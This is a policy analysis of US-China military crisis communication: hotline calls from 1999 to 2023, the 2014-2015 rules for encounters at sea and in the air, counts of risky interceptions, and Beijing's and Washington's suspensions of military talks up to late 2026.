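**The Milley calls, 2020 and 2021.** In autumn 2020 Chinese leaders feared that President Trump might attack China before the American election. One rumour, which the South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* called unfounded, was that the United States planned to strike Chinese-claimed islands in the South China Sea. On 30 October General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and told him that the United States was not about to attack.

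They spoke again on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that the Chinese had asked for the call on 31 December, before the riot, though many accounts treat the call as a response to it. If so, the request is a rare example of Beijing using the military channel to ask for a conversation. It also suggests that the October call had not settled Chinese worries for good.

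The calls later caused a quarrel in Washington. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that Milley had promised to warn Li if an attack was coming, and Trump's allies accused him of acting behind the president's back. Milley testified that the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had directed the first call. He said he had coordinated both calls with civilian officials, and that eight people had sat in on the first and eleven on the second. Christopher Miller, acting defence secretary by January, said he had not authorised the second call. The dispute matters for future calls because a general who expects to be accused of disloyalty may say less, and the officer at the other end may doubt that he speaks for the president.

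On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had spent several days crossing the United States. Washington called it a surveillance craft, while Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon that had drifted off course. US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. According to Freeman and McFarland, American officials had thought the Defense Telephone Link was meant for exactly this kind of event.

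The refusal began a long gap in contact between the two countries' defence chiefs, though it was not the only cause. Austin and Wei had last met in November 2022. Austin next spoke to a Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, by video in April 2024. The two met in Singapore at the end of May, in what Semafor reported was the first face-to-face meeting between the countries' defence chiefs in 18 months.

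### Why Beijing talked in 2020 and refused in 2023

Relations were bad in both years, so hostility alone can't explain the difference. Hostility also didn't stop the United States from communicating with Russia. In February 2023, the same month that Wei declined Austin's call, the White House told the Kremlin in advance that President Biden was going to Kyiv, even though the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia.

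China's response more likely depended on what the caller had to offer. In 2020 Milley offered Chinese leaders an assurance they badly wanted, that nobody was about to attack them. Li could listen without admitting anything. In 2023 Austin wanted an explanation for a Chinese balloon. Wei would have had to defend it or concede a mistake, and he could expect the Americans to publish their version of the conversation. The balloon was already in the sea, so Beijing had no urgent danger of its own to discuss.

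The 2020 call was also better prepared. Retired officers and scholars had carried Chinese fears to the Pentagon through unofficial meetings, and Freeman and McFarland give these contacts part of the credit. Esper had sent a reassurance through military channels earlier in October, and the Chinese defence ministry had mentioned it publicly the day before Milley called. A new working group on crisis communications had also met that week. Milley's call therefore confirmed a message the Chinese side had already heard and was prepared to accept. There was no such preparation in 2023, when most regular military talks had been frozen since the previous August and television cameras had followed the balloon for days.

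Two cases are too few to separate these influences. Austin and Milley both failed to reach their counterparts over Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, which fits both explanations. The American callers had no concession to offer while Beijing was staging a show of force, and Beijing was also protesting against the visit for political reasons. A case in which Beijing feared an attack and felt publicly insulted at the same time would be more informative.

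### What the silences cost

None of the unanswered calls led to fighting. The 1999 bombing, the 2001 collision and the 2023 shootdown were already over when Washington tried to call, and neither side was preparing to attack. The lack of an answer mostly wasted time and reduced goodwill.

The lack of contact probably did the most harm in 2001. During the first day, each government had to explain the collision to its own public without hearing from the other. American commanders and Chinese officials each blamed the other side's pilot, and both governments then had a public position to defend. American diplomats did not see the crew until late on 3 April. An early conversation could have dealt with the crew's condition and access to them before blame became the main dispute. It probably wouldn't have freed the crew much sooner, because Beijing wanted an apology and Washington did not think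 it owed one.

The Pentagon regretted missing the chance to discuss the balloon before it became a diplomatic quarrel, according to The Christian Science Monitor. But most of that quarrel had already happened. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, had called off a trip to Beijing on 3 February, the day before the shootdown and the refused call. A working hotline could still have helped the following week, when American fighters shot down three unidentified objects over North America, because Washington could have asked whether any were Chinese. Biden later said they were most likely private or research balloons.

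The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* counts nine major US-China political-military crises since 1949, including the Belgrade bombing, the EP-3 collision and the scare of 2020, but not the drone or the balloon. Apart from the approach to the Korean War, none seems to have carried a high risk of major war. Leaders on both sides mostly avoided extreme ultimatums and left each other room to step back. On that reading, caution kept the peace, and the hotlines had little to do with it. It also means that four of the five cases are weak evidence of how the hotlines would perform in a confrontation that was still escalating.

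The best evidence that poor communication can be disastrous comes from 1950, when China warned that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided North from South Korea. Washington had no direct line to Beijing, and Freeman and McFarland fault it for not asking whether the warnings were serious. The Quincy Institute instead says that China warned repeatedly and American leaders dismissed the warnings as a bluff. If so, a hotline might only have carried another warning that they didn't believe.

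The Vietnam War is a more hopeful case. China visibly prepared for a larger role in the war, and Beijing told Washington, through clearer channels than in Korea, that it would answer escalation only in kind. The United States kept its ground war in South Vietnam, and China did not send its forces into a direct war with American troops. The message was one Washington could understand, and China's earlier intervention in Korea gave Washington reason to believe it. A hotline can help a government send a clear message but can do little to make the other side believe it.

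### The case for text

Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, argues that a written line might suit the Chinese system better than a telephone, and Freeman and McFarland endorse his argument. Engineers can more easily protect a text-only line against damage in a war. Chinese officials who need permission to talk could also receive a message, take it to their superiors and answer later. Washington and Moscow kept to written messages when they improved their own hotline in the 1980s, adding a fax connection that FAS dates to 1986.

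Ruhl would also let the receiving side acknowledge a message without formally replying to it. In a full version, an American duty officer could send a message, and the terminal in Beijing would automatically return a time-stamped receipt. A Chinese duty officer would then confirm having read the message and pass it up, without commenting on its content, and the leaders would reply when they were ready. No Chinese official would have to take responsibility for the automatic receipt, and the duty officer's confirmation would not commit Beijing to anything.

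At present, an American official who hears nothing can't tell whether a request was lost, is awaiting a decision or was refused. A receipt would show within minutes whether it had arrived. On 1 April 2001, Washington could have sent the crew's names, the facts of the emergency landing and a request for access, and known that they had arrived. In 1999, Jiang could have read a private apology on the first day without having to decide whether to talk to Clinton.

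A receipt would help less in the other cases. The Chinese crew in 2016 acknowledged the American radio messages but kept the drone anyway. In 2023 the Chinese side refused Austin's request, so it had clearly received it. A receipt also carries some risk, since an American commander who knows the Chinese side has read a message might take its silence as a threat. The two governments would need to agree beforehand that a receipt confirms only delivery and that a long wait for a reply is normal.

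A request for a call on the Defense Telephone Link must be in writing and state a reason, so the present procedure could serve as a basic text line. In an emergency, the Pentagon could put its whole message in the request. The Chinese side would then have the most urgent information even if nobody agreed to the call. Adding a prompt acknowledgment of receipt would be a small change to an arrangement that both militaries have accepted.

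### The working group and the unsigned memorandum

The two militaries also have a forum for discussing how they would communicate in a crisis, the Crisis Communications Working Group. It first met during the October 2020 scare, although the Quincy Institute dates its creation to 2019. The American participants came from the defence secretary's office, the Joint Staff and Indo-Pacific Command. The Chinese side sent officers from the Central Military Commission and the Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea. The Pentagon said the two sides had agreed on the need to communicate in a timely way during a crisis and to review each crisis together afterwards.

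The group then met rarely. By August 2021, defence officials had gone more than nine months without meeting to discuss crisis management, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). In May 2024 the two defence ministers planned to convene a crisis-communications group by the end of that year. The Chinese defence ministry counted the meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 as the fourth. If that count starts in 2020, the group has met four times in six years, though American officials call the meeting annual.

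Other contacts also resumed. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, spoke to the head of China's Southern Theatre Command. But Politico, quoted in The Watch, judged that the renewed talks had still not produced a reliable crisis link between senior leaders or between commanders at sea and in the air. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, announced after meeting Dong that the two countries would set up military channels "to deconflict and deescalate", according to Pritchett (2025), *US, China agree to open direct military hotline after Xi-Trump summit*. Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect.

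Ten months later, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing better ways to communicate. A statement released after the visit included a promise to sign a memorandum "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

By early December, neither government had announced the signing of the promised memorandum. After the working group met in November, Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which summarises the American readout, reported only that the officials had discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese defence ministry's statement of 13 November mentioned carrying out the presidents' agreements and avoiding miscalculation, but not the memorandum.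 Two days later, in the report that blamed the delay on disagreements within the American administration, Церковный added that negotiators were trying to finish before the presidents met in Shenzhen. The presidents met on 19 November, and Xinhua's account of the meeting did not mention the memorandum.

If the report about the delay is right, it complicates the usual American complaint that Beijing is the reluctant party. The evidence is thin, since it comes from unnamed sources and does not identify who objected or why. A journalist asked the Chinese defence ministry about reports that Hegseth and Paparo may soon visit China, and the ministry neither confirmed nor denied the visit. Such a trip would be a natural occasion to sign.

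The memorandum's usefulness will depend on whether it changes the steps where earlier calls stalled. The 2015 procedure already commits both militaries to timely communication in general terms. A new text would go further if it shortened the 24-hour limit for a reply, or authorised a Chinese duty officer to acknowledge an urgent message without first asking the leadership. The officials who met in November, a Pentagon director for China and the deputy head of a Chinese military bureau, could work out such details, but in a crisis both would be waiting for instructions from superiors who did not attend.

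## Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

Besides hotlines, which are useful after a collision, the United States and China have agreements meant to prevent collisions. Crews have far more occasion to use these agreements. American and Chinese experts told International Crisis Group that most encounters are safe and professional, partly because the crews have had decades of practice. There is disagreement about why some encounters are unsafe or unprofessional, and about whether written rules make any difference to them.

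### Meetings in 1998, rules in 2014

The two defence ministers, William Cohen and Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Beijing on 19 January 1998. Its text, *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (US Department of Defense, 1998), provides for a yearly meeting of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each delegation, and for working groups of specialists. The suggested topics include search and rescue and how ships should communicate when they meet, but the agreement itself contains no rules for how a ship or aircraft should behave. Both sides have to agree on the agenda, so either can block a topic. They keep the details of their discussions private.

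China long refused to go further. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by US Indo-Pacific Command, it thought an agreement on encounters would imply that the two countries were adversaries, as the United States and the Soviet Union had been. In June 2013 Xi Jinping suggested to Barack Obama that the two militaries explore confidence-building measures. In August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew over, under and in front of an American P-8 patrol aircraft more than 200 kilometres east of Hainan, coming within 15 metres of it (Kraska and Pedrozo, 2016, *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*). According to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, American and Chinese officers then negotiated for eight weeks and produced two memoranda in time for Obama's visit to Beijing in November.

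The first, the US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014), covers less than its title suggests, since neither side has to announce an exercise or a missile launch. One annex covers briefings on policy documents, such as a new defence white paper. The other covers invitations to watch exercises, which the host should send at least eight weeks ahead. Neither side may reveal what it has been told without the other's consent, so outsiders can hardly judge whether either side learned anything.

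The second memorandum contains the rules of behaviour. It draws on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 navies, including those of the US and China, had adopted in China that April. The code lists English phrases and coloured flares for crews to use. It also advises captains not to aim guns, missiles or fire-control radar (the radar that guides weapons) at another ship, or shine lights on its bridge, according to Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts*. In 2015 the two militaries added an annex for encounters between aircraft.

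| Text | Date | What it provides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMCA | 19 January 1998 | Regular meetings on safety | A duty to consult, which either side can end with three months' notice |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea | April 2014 | Signals, phrases and acts to avoid, for 21 navies | None |
| Notification memorandum | November 2014 | Policy briefings; invitations to exercises | None |
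| Rules-of-behaviour memorandum | 10 November 2014 | Rules for ships that meet at sea | None |
| Air annex | 15 and 18 September 2015 | Rules for military aircraft that meet | None |

Published accounts give different dates for the last two. Vera Files' *U.S., China agree to avoid unintended war* dates the rules of behaviour to 12 November 2014, when the presidents announced them. The signing date was 10 November, according to the US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior (Supplement)* (2015). The air annex has two dates because the Chinese side signed in Beijing on 15 September and the American side signed in Washington on 18 September.

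### The *Decatur* at Gaven Reef

In September 2018 the American destroyer *Decatur* sailed within 12 nautical miles of Gaven Reef, a Chinese-held outpost in the South China Sea, to contest China's maritime claims. A Chinese warship headed straight for it to force it away. The two ships came within 41 metres of each other, about a quarter of the *Decatur*'s length, before the American captain turned aside.

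If both crews had followed the rules, each would first have called the other on VHF channel 16, the international ship-to-ship radio channel, and used the code's English phrases to say what it was about to do. The Chinese captain could still have told the *Decatur* to leave.

Each ship should then have kept a "safe distance", for which the rules give no figure. Captains are supposed to consider visibility, traffic and hazards, and people can honestly disagree about what distance is safe. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told International Crisis Group that a close, fast interception might be unsafe with a novice at the controls and perfectly safe with an expert. Still, it is hard to see how 41 metres between two destroyers could be safe.

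A captain who thought the other ship was getting too close would sound five short blasts, the signal for danger. The crew of another American destroyer, the *Wayne E. Meyer*, practised that signal and the radio calls in the Yellow Sea, according to US Pacific Fleet.

Afterwards, officers could raise the case at the next MMCA meeting, where the two sides review how well crews have followed the rules. The Americans would presumably ask why the Chinese captain had come so close, and the Chinese would ask what the *Decatur* was doing there. Nobody at the meeting can rule on who was right. According to a PLA statement reported by CGTN (2026), the two sides met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026 and assessed compliance since the previous year's meeting. They agreed that communication helps frontline troops act more professionally, and the Chinese side protested against American "close-in reconnaissance".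 The statement included no specific incidents or figures.

A Chinese officer could also argue that the rules never applied to the *Decatur*. Experts from both countries agree that they don't cover either country's territorial sea, the waters within 12 nautical miles of its coast. China claims Gaven Reef, and the United States takes no position on who owns it, so the two navies had no shared view of whose waters they were in. They did share one binding set of rules, the international collision regulations of 1972, which apply to every ship flying either country's flag, including warships. The two governments acknowledged this in the preamble to the US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014).

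### Counting dangerous encounters

Both countries publish numbers, but they count different things.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Pacific Fleet | 2016 to late 2018 | "Unsafe and/or unprofessional" encounters with Chinese forces | 18 |
| Pentagon | March to May 2020 | "Concerning" incidents between aircraft over the South China Sea | At least 9 |
| Pentagon | Autumn 2021 to autumn 2023 | "Coercive and risky" interceptions of American aircraft | More than 180 |
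| Beijing think tank | 2020 | American reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea | Nearly 1,000 |
| Beijing think tank | 2021 | The same | 1,200 |
| Beijing think tank | 2025 | Missions by large reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea | About 1,200 |

The Pentagon announced the figure of 180 interceptions of US aircraft in October 2023 and said it exceeded the total for the previous decade. In some of them, Chinese pilots flew very close at high speed or released flares near the US aircraft. Including interceptions of allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300. A week after the announcement, by the American account, a Chinese fighter flew within about three metres of a B-52 bomber at night.

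Most encounters passed without complaint, although these numbers are large. Hu Bo estimates that there are more than ten meetings a day, or at least 7,300 in two years, and 180 is about one in 40 of those. The share for aircraft is probably higher, because Hu's estimate includes ships.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to resume military talks. American officials said in 2024 that the most dangerous interceptions had become rarer, but how much rarer is unclear without a later count that uses the same definition. In December 2024, a senior US defence official still named unsafe behaviour that risked an accident among the most immediate worries (US Department of Defense, *Senior Defense Official Briefs on 2024 China Military Power Report*, 2024).

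If interceptions did become rarer, it may be because the Americans were flying less. Chinese figures give some evidence against that. The South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, a Beijing think tank that works from open sources, counted about as many reconnaissance missions in 2025 as in 2021 (the 2025 figure is from Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks*, 2026). *US presence in South China Sea noted* (Li, 2026) reports that close-in reconnaissance increased that year, although aircraft carriers and bombers showed signs of fatigue. The think tank calls its own reports incomplete, and they cover only one sea, while the Pentagon's count covered the whole region. The figures therefore make fewer flights a less likely explanation for the improvement, but don't rule it out.

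The counts also leave out what each side would rather not discuss. The American figures cover only Chinese conduct, so they omit cases such as the American destroyer that, according to a Chinese official in April 2021, had "threatened the safety" of both sides while watching a Chinese aircraft carrier group. Swift conceded that American officials sometimes call Chinese crews unprofessional for political reasons, such as looking tough at home. The Chinese figures measure how often American aircraft came, not how dangerously anyone flew.

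### Whether the flights should happen at all

The reconnaissance flights matter to both militaries because they collect information each would need in a war. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) calls surveillance and command systems the "tip of the spear" for both sides, each of which wants its own systems to dominate in the seas near China.

For years the two governments argued over whether a coastal state may legally regulate foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200 nautical miles from shore and gives the state economic rights such as fishing and drilling. China and about two dozen other countries say it may, while the United States and most others say it may not. The gap has narrowed as China has begun to operate in other countries' zones. Chinese experts now tend to say that their objection is about security and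 politics, and they point out that Chinese law does not explicitly forbid military activity in the zone.

The legal dispute has narrowed, but China objects to the flights as much as before. Redden and Saunders (2012), writing for the American National Defense University, argued that harassment was meant to raise the costs and risks of surveillance until Washington changed its behaviour. They thought the existing rules were adequate but China sometimes had a reason to break them, which they called "selective noncompliance". If they are right, a Chinese pilot who flies dangerously close may be acting as intended, and a better definition of "safe distance" won't help.

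### Why the rules bind weakly

Under the 2015 air annex, pilots should follow international rules on navigation and communication "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". Because of this exception, a pilot whose mission is to drive an American aircraft away can argue that keeping a safe distance would defeat the mission.

Kraska and Pedrozo, who both taught at the US Naval War College, think the annex made things worse. The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation already reflected a legal duty to fly with "due regard" for other aircraft, but the annex says only that pilots "should" act consistently with the convention, where Kraska and Pedrozo wanted "shall". It encourages crews to talk to each other but says they don't have to. It also tells intercepted aircraft to avoid reckless manoeuvres, which Kraska and Pedrozo say supports China's version of the 2001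 collision, in which the slow American EP-3 turned into the Chinese fighter.

Their complaint about the wording is fair, but the harm they describe would mostly arise when the two sides argue over a crash. No court is likely to rule on an interception, so a weaker legal duty may matter little in practice. The annex also gave pilots some concrete instructions, including to avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures" (reported in The Himalayan Times, *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*). Glaser (2015) thought the annex deserved more attention than it got (*Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters*).

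Many of the vessels that cause trouble are outside the rules. The 2014 code does not cover coast guards or civilian vessels, which China has increasingly used to back its claims, according to NDTV. The civilian vessels include the maritime militia, fishing boats that work with the Chinese military. In 2015 Obama and Xi promised to develop norms for coast guards, but six years later there were none. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer collided with a Chinese coast guard ship while both were chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal. If the Philippine vessel had been American, the rules of behaviour would have covered the destroyer but not the coast guard ship.

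The United States and China could in principle have used the MMCA meetings to fill some of these gaps, for example by agreeing on distances. International Crisis Group found that the delegations had made little progress because they spent so much time arguing over whether China's objections to the American presence belonged on the agenda. In 2005 the two sides created a separate dialogue for policy disputes so that the MMCA could concentrate on safety, but another dispute over the agenda prevented the meeting planned for December 2020.

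### Habit and orders

Some experts believe the rules and meetings have made Chinese crews more professional over two decades by getting the PLA used to standard international practice. *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) reports that American and Chinese officials have also called the rules of behaviour effective, and that the Pentagon continued to publicise unsafe encounters after the rules were signed. Doshi (2020) concluded that the rules were neither binding nor effective at reducing dangerous behaviour.

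The history since 2015 suggests that political orders explain the large swings in risky interceptions better than habit does. The texts did not change between 2015 and 2023, yet risky interceptions rose steeply from 2021 as relations worsened, too quickly for crews to have forgotten their training. The timing of the later improvement also supports this. The MMCA did not meet between December 2021 and April 2024, according to VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*, so if interceptions became rarer soon after the November 2023 summit, the change began before officers met again to review cases.

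Chinese leaders can impose restraint when they want it. In 2020, with both militaries active in the South China Sea, Beijing told its forces "not to fire the first shot", according to sources quoted in the South China Morning Post's *South China Sea Chinese military told not fire first shot*. Hu has written that applying the rules of behaviour requires a "positive political atmosphere", which is close to conceding that restraint depends on whether leaders want it.

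The rules still have some use. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told NDTV that the 2014 code was designed only to avert accidents caused by reckless or overly assertive captains in open waters. Two crews who both want to pass safely can still collide if one misreads the other's turn, and agreed signals reduce that danger whatever the state of relations. They may partly explain why so few of the daily encounters go wrong. Leaders who want restraint can also order their pilots to follow existing rules, which is quicker than writing new instructions during a dispute.

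China's treatment of other countries' aircraft offers a rough comparison. In October 2026 Manila accused a Chinese fighter of repeatedly flying close to a Philippine military aircraft on a routine patrol, while Beijing said the aircraft had entered its airspace illegally, according to CNA's *China, Philippines trade accusations over South China Sea aircraft encounter* (2026). The Philippines is not a party to the US-China air annex. If Chinese pilots now keep farther from American aircraft than from Philippine ones, the annex might be the reason, but Beijing's much better relations with Washington than with Manila in 2026 could also explain the difference on their own.

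## Suspending talks, and the channels that stay open

Both governments have suspended military talks to protest something the other did elsewhere. Beijing has done so more often, usually over Taiwan. The maritime safety meetings lapsed for more than two years before April 2024, mostly because Beijing cancelled them over a politician's trip to the island. Washington's suspensions have tended to last longer.

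### What a government gains by breaking off talks

A government that cancels a meeting to punish another loses little if it never valued the meeting much, and it can reverse the decision at any time. But cancelling hurts only if the other side wants the talks more, as American officials usually have. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a history written for Congress, reports the worry that American enthusiasm gave the PLA leverage. The PLA could break off contacts, blame American "obstacles" and then choose when to resume. The obstacles it named were mainly arms sales to Taiwan, surveillance near China's coast and an American law limiting military contacts.

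Chinese officers would describe suspending talks differently. They want political agreement before practical contacts, as a 1999 CNA Corporation study summarised by Kan also found. Stopping the contacts therefore makes sense to them when the other side seems to have broken the agreement.

| Start | Who broke off | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | United States | Killing of protesters in Beijing | Military contacts and arms sales | 4 years 5 months for contacts; the arms ban remains |
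| May 1995 | China | American visa for Taiwan's president | A Chinese air force commander's tour | About 3 months until the next senior visit |
| May 1999 | China | Bombing of the Belgrade embassy | Military contacts | About 8 months |
| April 2001 | United States | EP-3 collision | Ship visits and social contacts; other contacts needed individual approval | About a year and a half until the main defence talks resumed |
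| October 2007 | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | Maritime safety meeting | About 4 months |
| October 2008 | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | Some exchanges and non-proliferation talks | About 5 months until the next policy talks |
| January 2010 | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | Some exchanges and senior visits | About 8 months |
| September 2011 | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | Visits and joint drills | Under 3 months until the next senior talks |
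| May 2018 | United States | Chinese weapons on islands in the South China Sea | Invitation to a naval exercise | China was still absent in 2024 |
| August 2022 | China | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Three military dialogues | 17 to 25 months |

Beijing also left a cyber working group in 2014 after the United States indicted PLA officers, and it halted nuclear talks in July 2024 over arms sales.

Many of China's suspensions were narrower than they sounded. In autumn 2007 Beijing refused to hold the maritime safety meeting and turned American warships away from Hong Kong, but it still sent a general to Washington that December for the main defence talks. After the 2010 suspension, Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior American officer, said he knew of no military activity already under way that China had called off. Beijing mostly held back visits that the two sides had discussed but not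 yet scheduled, and an American aircraft carrier visited Hong Kong that February.

Talks often resumed around the time the two leaders met. The PLA invited the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, to Beijing in January 2011 partly to improve the atmosphere for President Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington a few days later. Gates had hoped to go in 2010. A summit gives both sides a reason to repair relations, but the next one can be many months away.

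### August 2022

As speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi was next in line for the presidency after the vice-president. No speaker had visited Taiwan since 1997. Pelosi first planned to go in April 2022 but postponed the trip, which gave Beijing months to object and prepare. On 28 July President Xi warned President Biden about Taiwan during a phone call that lasted more than two hours. Pelosi landed in Taipei on 2 August anyway and left the next day.

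Each side learned the other's position from the presidents' call, but the call could not settle their disagreement about who was responsible for the trip. Biden had no legal power to stop Pelosi. For *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, Scobell, Shao and colleagues (2025) interviewed more than a dozen American officials and analysts and a similar number in China. The Americans thought Beijing had wrongly assumed that a president could give orders to Congress, though some wondered whether Beijing was only pretending to believe this.

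On 4 August the PLA began exercises in six zones around Taiwan and fired missiles, some of them over the island. The next day Beijing announced eight countermeasures. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) begins by "canceling" three sets of military talks: those between regional commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. Beijing also suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, criminal investigations, transnational crime, drugs and climate change, according to OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022).

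Beijing may have used "cancelling", which sounds more final than "suspending", only to mean that it was calling off particular events. *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan*, an American translation of the Chinese announcement by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, lists a phone call between commanders first and a working meeting second. All three dialogues resumed in 2024.

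Beijing formally stopped the routine meetings but did not announce that it would also stop answering the emergency telephone lines, as it did that week. South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip* pointed out that direct lines still existed between the defence ministers and between the chiefs of staff. South China Morning Post's *China ‘justified’ in cancelling defence talks with US* cited a Politico report that senior Chinese officers had not returned calls from Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley.

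The Chinese defence ministry called the countermeasures a "necessary warning" and "moderate", according to China Daily. Chinese observers told China Daily (2022) that losing the talks raised the risk of conflict, and that the United States was fully responsible. The warning evidently drew some of its force from that risk.

The Americans Scobell and colleagues interviewed believed that neither government wanted a fight. Pelosi's aircraft took a route chosen to avoid the PLA, and Beijing moved no aircraft into the area until she had left. The two governments also talked through diplomats. One interviewee described unpublished contacts with an "almost daily rhythm" in the months around the visit, and a Chinese vice foreign minister summoned the American ambassador on the night Pelosi arrived.

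But diplomats would have had trouble explaining a military accident quickly. Chinese missiles landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone on 4 August. Several of the American interviewees thought Beijing had not intended this, and one guessed that the PLA had used an inaccurate map. If a missile had hit a Japanese ship, Milley would have needed to ask a Chinese general whether the strike was deliberate, but Chinese generals were not returning his calls that week.

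### Fifteen months to a summit

Biden and Xi first tried to repair relations in November 2022, when they met in Indonesia and agreed to restart much of the suspended communication, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). The balloon affair in February 2023 stopped the recovery. In April, China held live-fire drills around Taiwan after Taiwanese President Tsai Ing-wen met the new House speaker, Kevin McCarthy, in California.

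By summer Beijing had added the lifting of sanctions to its demands. In June 2023 China turned down a meeting between Austin and its defence minister, General Li Shangfu. Washington had sanctioned Li in 2018, before he became minister, over purchases of Russian weapons. China's embassy said the United States should lift its "illegal unilateral sanctions" to create better conditions for talks, according to South China Morning Post's *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*. American officers also complained that Chinese regional commanders were declining their calls. In August Mara Karlin, a senior Pentagon official, said the Chinese "have not been enthusiastic" about setting up channels (The Washington Times, 2023).

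Washington never lifted the sanctions on Li. Beijing dismissed him that October for its own reasons, and his successor was not under sanctions. Under the agreement the presidents reached at their November summit, the defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, 17 months after China called them off. The maritime meetings resumed after 20 months, and the call between regional commanders after 25 months.

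The presidents' agreement therefore did not restore everything at once. The commanders' call, which could matter most in an accident at sea, came last.

### When Washington breaks off

The United States imposed the longest complete break in military contacts. President George H. W. Bush suspended them in June 1989, after Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing, and they stayed suspended until a senior Pentagon official went back to renew them in November 1993. Congress wrote the ban on arms sales to China into law in 1990.

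In 1999 Congress also set permanent limits on contacts with the PLA, in the defence law for fiscal year 2000. The law forbids the defence secretary to approve any contact that would create a security risk by exposing the PLA to any of 12 areas, including nuclear operations, advanced logistics, surveillance and military space operations. It makes exceptions for search and rescue and humanitarian work, and it does not bar telephone calls between officers. Supporters feared that visiting Chinese officers would learn how to fight American forces. The PLA calls the law an obstacle, but in 2010 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that no current exchange came close to its limits.

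After the EP-3 collision in April 2001, a Pentagon memo proposed suspending all contacts. The White House objected, so Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had each contact reviewed individually. He ruled out social contacts and visits to China by American ships and aircraft, because "it really wasn't business as usual". The two sides still held a special maritime safety meeting in Guam that September to discuss how to prevent another collision. Rumsfeld kept the most relevant channel open and cut the ceremonial ones, roughly the reverse of what Beijing did in 2022.

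In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to the Rim of the Pacific naval exercise near Hawaii, which Chinese ships had joined in 2014 and 2016. The Pentagon cited the weapons China had placed on disputed islands in the South China Sea. Congress then barred China from the exercise until it removed the weapons and stopped building up the islands. Excluding China did little harm to crisis communication, because the exercise was mainly a chance for crews to train together.

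Contacts can also dwindle without a formal break. Haenle counted 41 military exchanges in 2014 and fewer than 20 a year during President Trump's first term.

### Whether the other side gave way

China's suspensions do not seem to have worked as pressure, since American arms sales to Taiwan did not fall. After the crisis of 1995 and 1996, Washington increased its arms sales and its ties with Taiwan's military. In October 2008, China suspended exchanges over an arms package worth about $6 billion, but two more packages of about the same size followed in January 2010 and September 2011.

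The best evidence that suspending talks affected arms sales is that Washington announced no major sale to Taiwan between September 2011 and December 2015. But the 2011 break was one of the mildest, and the longer one in 2010 had not prevented the 2011 sale. Taiwan also had large orders still to pay for, and its relations with Beijing were unusually good in those years. Suspensions may have had more influence on timing, since a president who expects an angry reaction to each announcement has reason to make fewer of them. Kan notes that Presidents Bush and Obama held back pending sales and announced them all on one day, and that Obama announced none in 2009, the year of his first visit to China.

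Beijing's suspension of talks in 2022 did not reduce American support for Taiwan either. Four weeks later, Washington announced a further $1.1 billion in arms sales. In 2023, with the talks still suspended, it approved military aid to Taiwan for the first time under a programme normally reserved for sovereign states. But McCarthy met Tsai in California instead of Taipei, possibly because of what happened after Pelosi's trip. If so, the missiles are a more likely reason than the cancelled meetings.

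Beijing gained something more definite from suspending cooperation on drugs. It had long objected to American trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute, and Washington lifted them in November 2023 as the two governments resumed work against the opioid fentanyl. The Biden administration badly wanted that cooperation, and lifting the restrictions was a small concession. Ending arms sales to Taiwan would have been a far larger one, and Washington did not value a few defence meetings enough to make it.

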